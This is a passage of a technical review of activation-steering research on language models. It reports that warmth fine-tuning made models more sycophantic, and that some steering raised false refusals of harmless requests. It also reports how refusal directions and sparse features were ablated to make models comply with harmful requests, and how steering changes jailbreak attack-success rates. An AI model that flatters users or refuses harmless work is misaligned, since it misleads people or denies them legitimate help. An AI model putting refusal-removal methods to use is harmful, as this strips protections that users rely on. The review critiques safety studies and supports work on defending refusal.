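| Attack success | 61.0% → 22.0% | 72.3% → 4.4% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Trait remaining | 94.6% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
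| **Sycophancy data and vector** | | | |
| Attack success | 8.2% → 11.9% | 20% → 14% | 48% → 48% |
| Trait remaining | 27.9% | 59.8% | 76.4% |

Steering with the hallucination vector lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 85 percentage points, but the models still hallucinated in most of their answers. Most of the change in refusal occurred by c = 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. A developer who measured only hallucination would have concluded that steering at this strength had almost no effect.

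Tang and colleagues infer that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. The measured behaviour did change more for refusal, but the vector's effect inside the model could be equally strong for both. The training data had raised the hallucination rate close to its maximum, where even a large internal change barely affects the rate, as in the calculation for Buchan's sycophancy vector. By the same formula, an internal change that cuts an attack success rate from 73% to 5% would cut a hallucination rate of 99.97% only to 98%. Training data that induced less hallucination would allow a fairer comparison.

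Preventative steering may also have worked poorly against hallucination because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Grant and colleagues also steered only one layer and got little protection.

### When the safety benchmarks disagree

With the sycophancy vector, whether safety improved or worsened depended on the benchmark. In Qwen 7B, fewer attacks succeeded on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but unsafe compliance on XSTest rose slightly. In Llama, more attacks succeeded on HarmBench, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell.

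The changes in Llama are small enough to be noise. All the exact HarmBench percentages fit a set of 159 requests. If the set has that size, the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% means the model answered 19 requests instead of 13. The sampling error for such a difference is about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the rise. The fall on XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%, is about four of its 200 unsafe prompts.

One larger change occurred in Qwen 14B, where sycophancy steering raised unsafe compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59%, well beyond the sampling error. Unsafe compliance fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT and did not change on HarmBench, so a developer using only HarmBench would have found no side effect.

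The benchmarks also diverged for hallucination. Scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT approached zero in both Qwen models, but XSTest scores levelled off at about 25% to 30% in the smaller model and 37% to 43% in the larger one. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that steering restored refusal for some kinds of request but not others. The benchmarks may instead have diverged because they measure different things. For XSTest, the judge decides whether the model complied or refused, while StrongREJECT also scores how useful the answer would be to an attacker. A model that invents its answers could comply without giving usable help, which would count against it on XSTest but much less on StrongREJECT.

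Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and reported no confidence intervals. The large falls in attack success are probably real, because they appear in all three models and are too big to come from the choice of prompts. The shape of the curves is much less certain. In Llama, for example, attack success fell to 14.5% at c = 2.25 and rose to 22.0% at c = 3. That is a difference of 12 requests between two training runs, and the first run gave the lowest of the 13 points on the curve.

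The usual checks would have missed all of these changes. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. MMLU is a particularly weak check, because when Izawa and colleagues steered models during inference, scores changed by less than 0.5% for five of six traits, even at strengths where the models' ordinary answers had become incoherent.

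Tang and colleagues don't report results for the safe prompts in XSTest, so it is also unknown whether the steered models refused too much. If the hallucination vector made the models refuse more in general, they would have refused more harmless requests too.

### Did the vector improve refusal or limit the damage?

Training on the hallucination data seriously weakened refusal by itself. Without steering, Llama answered 61% of the HarmBench requests after training on hallucination data and 8% after training on sycophancy data. The figures were 72% and 20% for Qwen 7B, and 91% and 48% for Qwen 14B. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the vector's effect may come from counteracting this weakening of refusal.

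They don't report attack success rates for the original models, so the final result is hard to judge. If the original Llama answered 5% of the requests, for example, 22% after steering is still a large loss of safety. Preventative steering would then have made the training less harmful without making the model safer than it was before training.

Even harmless training data can weaken refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one epoch of training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, substantially raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two of the models that Tang and colleagues used. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics. According to *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless data can still distinguish harmful requests from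 harmless ones but are more likely to comply.

Hallucination data may be worse than most because it trains a model to answer questions when it should say that it doesn't know. If admitting ignorance and refusing for safety share a direction, training that weakens the first would also weaken the second. Adding the hallucination vector during training could prevent this in the same way that it prevents hallucination. The vector would already push the model towards answering, so training would shift the weights less in that direction.

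Alternatively, the vector might interfere with learning from this data more broadly, as the evil vector interfered with learning to write in capitals. The model would then keep refusing because it learned less from the data overall, whether or not the vector overlaps with the refusal direction.

A few more experiments could separate these explanations. If a random vector of the same length protected refusal just as well, the direction would not matter. Grant and colleagues' random vector hardly affected how much evil the model learned, but they did not measure refusal. Training on clean data with the hallucination vector would show whether it strengthens refusal when there is little damage to prevent. Chen and Arditi have already trained such models and would only need to run the safety benchmarks on them.

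### Why other studies found the opposite

Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering Llama-3-8B away from hallucination raised its attack success rate from under 1% to 75%. Tang and colleagues also used a hallucination vector to reduce hallucination, but in their experiments attack success fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues steered an intact chat model that refused almost every harmful request, so its refusal could hardly improve. Tang and colleagues' models had much more room for improvement because they had lost much of their refusal in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their model while steering it, whereas Tang and colleagues removed the vector before testing and measured its lasting effect on the weights. Hallucination barely fell in Tang and colleagues' Llama model, so greater truthfulness can't explain why its refusal improved.

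The vectors may not represent the same thing either. Mahmoud and colleagues' direction came largely from common misconceptions, while the persona vector comes from answers a model gave when told to hallucinate and when told not to. If the persona vector points away from refusal, as suggested above, subtracting it from a running model should strengthen refusal and adding it during training should protect refusal, but neither prediction applies to a direction made from misconceptions.

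Tang and colleagues could have tested the first prediction. They subtracted the persona vectors from the original models but measured only the traits and coherence in that condition. Running the safety benchmarks on those models would be much closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' design. It would also allow a comparison with Li and colleagues' finding that steering a running model away from sycophancy tends to strengthen refusal.

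### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train character traits on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 answers from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content or accuracy.

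The warm models' factual error rate was higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. When the user said they were sad, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models was 11.9 points.

Sycophancy increased as well. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', compared with about 7 points higher when the user gave no opinion. So roughly two thirds of the 11-point gap existed without a user opinion, and the rest came from the warm models giving in to the user more often.

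Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control that Tang and colleagues' study lacks, fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the warm models' errors, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth.

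The side effects were almost the reverse of those in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but they became less accurate and more sycophantic. Refusal may have survived because Ibrahim and colleagues sampled the training data equally from six types of conversation, including refusals, to keep the models from learning to stop refusing. MMLU scores again gave little indication of the side effects. They stayed about the same in every model except the smallest, where they fell by 8.6 points.

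Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure directions, so their results are evidence of a side effect of training, not of overlap in the activations. Warmth and accuracy might share a direction, but GPT-4o might also have softened some corrections when it rewrote the answers, which would have taught the models to do the same. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which could miss a subtle change. But the rewriting is unlikely to be the whole cause, because telling three of the models to be warm, without any training, also made them less accurate, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

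## Attempts to remove the overlap between directions

When Li and colleagues projected refusal out of their steering vectors, most of the damage to refusal remained. A developer who wants to adjust several properties would have to make all the vectors independent of one another. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this for five personality traits, but steering one trait still changed the others almost as much as before.

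### Personality as a test case

The "Big Five" traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of them is a safety property, but they make a good test of whether directions are independent. Researchers can raise or lower each trait, whereas refusal of harmful requests is usually already near its maximum. A single questionnaire also measures all five, so intended effects and side effects are on the same scale.

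Personality traits are correlated in people, however, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that agreeable people tend to be conscientious. Side effects between these traits could therefore be larger than those between, say, refusal and fairness.

Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down along each trait while the models answered interview questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on every trait from 1 to 5. A vector's effect on a trait is the rating after steering up minus the rating after steering down, so it can't exceed 4.

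### Soft and hard orthonormalisation

Vectors are orthonormal if each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.6. A soft method removes part of the overlap:

a' = a − β (a·b) b

With β = 0.5, a' is (0.82, −0.24), and its cosine with b is 0.35. With β = 1 the overlap disappears, but the result depends on the order of the two directions, because only a changes.

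Hard orthonormalisation treats all the vectors alike. If D is a table with one vector per row, and G is the table of all their cosines, then

D' = G^(−1/2) D

For the two vectors above, this gives

a' = 1.19a − 0.40b = (0.95, −0.32)

b' = 1.19b − 0.40a = (0.32, 0.95)

Each vector has turned by 18°, and the two are now at right angles. A weaker version, called soft whitening, replaces G with (1 − γ)G + γI, where I is the identity matrix. With γ = 0.5, the cosine in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.37.

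The table shows the average effect on the steered trait, followed by the average of the largest absolute effect on any other trait. The cosines are for Llama.

| Method | Largest cosine left | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | – | 3.1 / 3.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Half of each large overlap removed | 0.53 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Large overlaps removed | 0.47 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 2.4 / 2.5 |
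| Soft whitening | 0 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 2.3 / 2.2 |
| Hard orthonormalisation | 0 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| All overlaps removed in sequence | 0 | 0.5 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 2.2 |

Hard orthonormalisation barely changed the intended effects. It reduced the largest side effects by about 7% in Llama and 14% in Ministral. With the orthonormal vectors, steering Llama towards openness raised openness by 2.9 points, but also raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0.

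Small differences between the rows mean little. Soft whitening can reduce every cosine to zero only if γ is practically zero, which makes it the same as the hard method. The rows for these two methods are therefore effectively repeats of one experiment, yet individual effects differ between them by up to 0.33 points.

The 0.5 in the last row is an average over five Llama vectors, two of which had the opposite of their intended effect. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of removal. But they report that one or more vectors kept −1.00 of the original signal, which suggests that the direction was exactly reversed. Some standard routines for this calculation return vectors with an arbitrary sign, so the fault may be easy to fix.

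They also found that fluency fell, and concluded that fluent text depends on the component that the traits share. For openness, the scores for steering up and down fell from 5.0 and 3.8 to about 4.4 and 2.8. But the original scores come from an earlier paper, and the method that removed only half of each large overlap lowered the scores about as much as the hard method did, so a difference between the two papers' experiments could explain the drop.

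### Why the side effects remained

Hard orthonormalisation makes the new directions orthogonal to each other, but they can still overlap with the original ones. In the example, a' is orthogonal to b' but still has a cosine of 0.32 with the original b. If the original b is a better direction for the second trait than b', steering along a' still moves that trait.

We can estimate this remaining overlap for Llama. The five new vectors kept 0.83 to 0.94 of the original signal, which is presumably their cosine with the old ones. The squared cosines of each new vector with the five old ones add up to 1. A vector that kept 0.83 therefore has a typical cosine of

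√((1 − 0.83²) ÷ 4) = 0.28

with each of the other four original directions. For 0.94 the figure is 0.17. Both are far above chance.

Removing the overlaps in sequence makes the later vectors perpendicular to the original directions of the earlier ones. Side effects in Llama averaged 1.6 points with this method and 2.2 with hard orthonormalisation across all 20 pairs of traits. Overlap that hard orthonormalisation leaves in place may therefore cause some of the remaining interference.

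But overlap can't be the whole cause of interference. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the original direction of an untargeted behaviour from the steering vector at every layer, and steering could still induce that behaviour, at rates of up to 60–80% in three cases. Later layers can turn a change to the activations that is perpendicular to a behaviour's direction into a side effect, as in the worked example with v⊥.

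The rating method may also exaggerate the side effects on personality. The decimals in the results fit averages over eight to ten answers, the number of questions the inventory has about each trait. The model therefore seems to have answered only questions about the steered trait, and the judge apparently rated those answers for all five traits. A gloomy answer to a question about talkativeness could lower the ratings for both extraversion and agreeableness, even if the model would have answered a question about kindness the same way without steering.

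### Steering several traits at once

Orthonormalisation is more useful for choosing steering strengths than for separating behaviours. *ORBIT* explains that when vectors overlap, the right strength for each depends on the strengths of the others. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a transformation after which steering along each vector changes exactly one coordinate. One of its examples uses the vectors for coordination and power, which have a correlation of 0.87.

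However, being able to change one coordinate without changing the other does not guarantee that only one behaviour will change. In the two-vector example, a' and b' are mixtures of a and b, so a developer could produce any combined push made with a' and b' by using the original vectors at different strengths.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) instead learn new vectors. They train the first as usual and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered along the earlier vectors. This should make each later vector work whether or not the others are active.

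Researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
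| In sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

Training the vectors in sequence worked much better than training them separately, but almost all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers applied the vectors at random layers. The choice of layer therefore mattered at least as much as training in sequence.

The method reduces interference between vectors that a developer uses together, but it may not reduce the side effects of a single vector. Hoppe and colleagues tried to keep openness and conscientiousness steady, but they report no scores for either. Interference also helps somewhat to produce the chosen profile, since Bhandari and colleagues found that steering Llama towards neuroticism lowers agreeableness by about 3 points.

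### Sparse features at matched strength

If a steering vector mixes several finer features, a sparse autoencoder might let a developer edit only the relevant ones. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared this approach with ordinary steering for suppressing refusal. They ranked features by their cosine similarity with the refusal direction and ablated between 50 and 3,200 of the top-ranked ones.

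In Gemma-2-9B, ablating 800 sparse features left the MMLU score at 69%, while ordinary steering lowered it from 68% to 63%. But the sparse ablation made the model comply with only 15% of the harmful requests, compared with 31% for ordinary steering, so its smaller side effect doesn't show that it is more precise. When the researchers chose strengths that gave similar compliance, ablating 800 features affected general abilities about as much as ordinary steering did, and ablating 1,600 harmed them more.

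When the researchers matched the total change to the activations, the sparse features produced 7 to 10 points more compliance than ordinary steering. This comparison was unfair because ordinary steering spread its change over all layers, while the sparse method concentrated it in layer 20. The researchers therefore also tested ordinary steering at layer 20, and in another condition restricted the refusal vector to the space spanned by the ablated features. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered coherently.

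| Relative change to activations | Sparse features | Refusal vector, same layer | Refusal vector, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The sparse features, which had done better before, now did worse. At the largest change, they also lowered school mathematics scores by 11 to 12 points more than either version of the vector did.

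Luo and colleagues report a large advantage for sparse features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but the only baseline they compared these features with was steering at all layers. The baseline also seems too weak in Llama, where it never produced more than 5.7% compliance, although Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same model with a difference-in-means vector. Luo and colleagues may have obtained a poorer vector because they subtracted activations for harmful requests the model complied with from activations for harmful requests it refused, instead of subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones.

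Ordinary steering was clearly better than amplifying the sparse features for strengthening refusal, which is what a developer would normally want. Reducing Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests from 91% to 30% lowered its school mathematics score by about 3 points with ordinary steering and by 19 points with the sparse features.

Ablating a small set of features can also cause damage that some benchmarks don't detect. Ablating 1,600 random features left the MMLU score almost unchanged but cut the mathematics score from 70% to 38%. No single feature in the dictionary controlled refusal, since none raised compliance above 4% on its own.

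Choosing features can reduce interference if it leaves out irrelevant parts of a vector, but these features came from the same refusal direction. The experiment shows that sparse editing isn't automatically more precise. The researchers did not compare the methods' side effects on other safety properties, such as honesty, sycophancy or fairness.

### Null-space steering

Another approach is to accept that a refusal vector has side effects and keep it away from harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

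h' = h + λ Δh

The table of numbers Δ turns the activation h into a steering vector, and λ sets the strength. Sheng and colleagues want

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless requests

Δh ≈ r for harmful requests

where r is the refusal vector. To satisfy the first condition, they look for dimensions in which the activations of harmless requests are always zero. These form the null space, and Δ may read only from it. They then use regression to fit the second condition as closely as possible.

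Suppose that harmless requests have activations such as (5, 0) and (8, 0), and a harmful one has (4, 2). The second dimension is the null space, so we can use

Δh = (h₂ ÷ 2) r

This adds nothing to the harmless requests and exactly r to the harmful one. Unlike conditional steering, it needs no threshold.

In a real model, harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every dimension. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the variation as zero in the dimensions where it is smallest, so the protection is approximate.

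They tested the method against seven kinds of attack. Each table cell shows the share of attacks that failed, followed by an average usefulness score from four benchmarks, which cover ordinary instructions, two kinds of mathematics, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% / 67 | 21% / 78 | 25% / 64 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% / 29 | 100% / 20 | 99% / 2 |
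| AlphaSteer | 92% / 67 | 97% / 76 | 98% / 62 |

This greatly improves the trade-off. The models also answered nearly as many of the dangerous-sounding harmless requests as before. Llama answered 91.2% of these 250 requests, down from 92.4%, a difference of three requests.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer, which had a worse trade-off than the paper's own gated method in three models, especially Qwen2.5-7B. In both this paper and AlphaSteer's, researchers compared their own method with a rival's, so neither comparison is independent.

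The null-space constraint prevents side effects on requests whose activations resemble those of the harmless training requests. If a question that tests sycophancy or fairness meets this condition, the method does not change the answer, however much the refusal vector overlaps with the directions for those properties. But the constraint gives no guarantee for unfamiliar harmless requests. In the example, an unfamiliar harmless request with an activation of (5, 1) would receive half of the refusal vector.

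Conditional steering can fail badly at this kind of generalisation. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, one such method scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks in all three models. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also found in *ALTSTEER* that this method's trigger responded to many harmless mathematics questions. AlphaSteer passed Sheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, but they report no tests for sycophancy, honesty or social bias.

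Like conditional steering, the method leaves the directions overlapping. The overlap matters little if the model just refuses, but it could matter if a developer used the method for a property such as honesty, where the model still has to give a full answer.

### Removing the most sensitive components

The methods above don't take into account how strongly later layers respond to a push. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure this response and remove the parts of a steering vector to which the model is most sensitive. They start from a loss:

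L(v) = −ln P(target word when steering with v)

For refusal the target word is "I", as in "I can't help with that". They then estimate the curvature of L, which says how quickly its slope changes as v moves in each direction. Where the curvature is high, a small change to the vector can have a large and erratic effect. If e₁ to e₁₅ are the 15 most sharply curved directions, the cleaned vector is

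v_clean = v − (v·e₁) e₁ − … − (v·e₁₅) e₁₅

This removes only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least √0.95, or about 0.97.

This small change to the vectors had large effects on behaviour. The original vectors, which were meant to strengthen refusal, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vectors raised it to between 88% and 98%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors lowered the rate from 62% to between 24% and 52%, while the cleaned ones raised it to about 75%. Cleaning improved the result in all 25 combinations of model, layer and task. The tasks included sycophancy and sentiment as well as refusal.

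Much of the gain from cleaning may come from repairing poor vectors. Azizi and colleagues built their vectors from only 20 pairs of examples. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues produced 100% refusal in their tests without any cleaning. On sycophancy, the original vectors made the models correct misconceptions less often, and cleaning only made this decline smaller. In a check with 200 samples per condition, the gains in the correction score ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

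The steering was also extremely strong. In Llama, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was about 19, while the default limit in *SteeringSafety* is 0.1. Cleaning evidently prevented some general disruption, since it cut the divergence by a factor of three to four, but that still left it at about 5 or 6. These results therefore provide little evidence about gentler steering.

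Azizi and colleagues also describe the sharp directions as adversarial, because steering along them gave the wrong result for 53% to 100% of inputs. They count a result as wrong if the target word is less probable than its opposite, whether or not steering caused this. Random directions also gave the wrong result for 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that the sharp directions work against the intended behaviour.

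In Qwen, cleaning the vector reduced one side effect, false refusals of harmless requests. The original vector raised these from 4% to 16%, and the cleaned one raised them to 11%. But the researchers measured these rates at a fifth of the strength they used for the main refusal results, so we don't know how many false refusals accompany a refusal rate of 98%.

To see what cleaning could do about interference, suppose a developer steers with a sycophancy vector v and wants to leave refusal alone. For a small push, the change in the refusal loss is approximately

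g·v + ½ v·Hv

where g is the slope of the refusal loss and H is its curvature. Making v perpendicular to g removes the first term, and removing the sharp directions of H reduces the second. A measured refusal direction may differ from g, which is another reason why projecting it out can leave side effects.

Azizi and colleagues compute the curvature for the behaviour they are steering, not for the one they want to protect. They argue that the sharp directions depend mostly on the later layers, so different behaviours may share them. If they do, removing the sharp directions for sycophancy from a sycophancy vector would also protect refusal. They already have vectors and curvature estimates for both behaviours, so they could test this by removing the sharp directions for refusal from the sycophancy vector and counting how many harmful requests the steered model answers.
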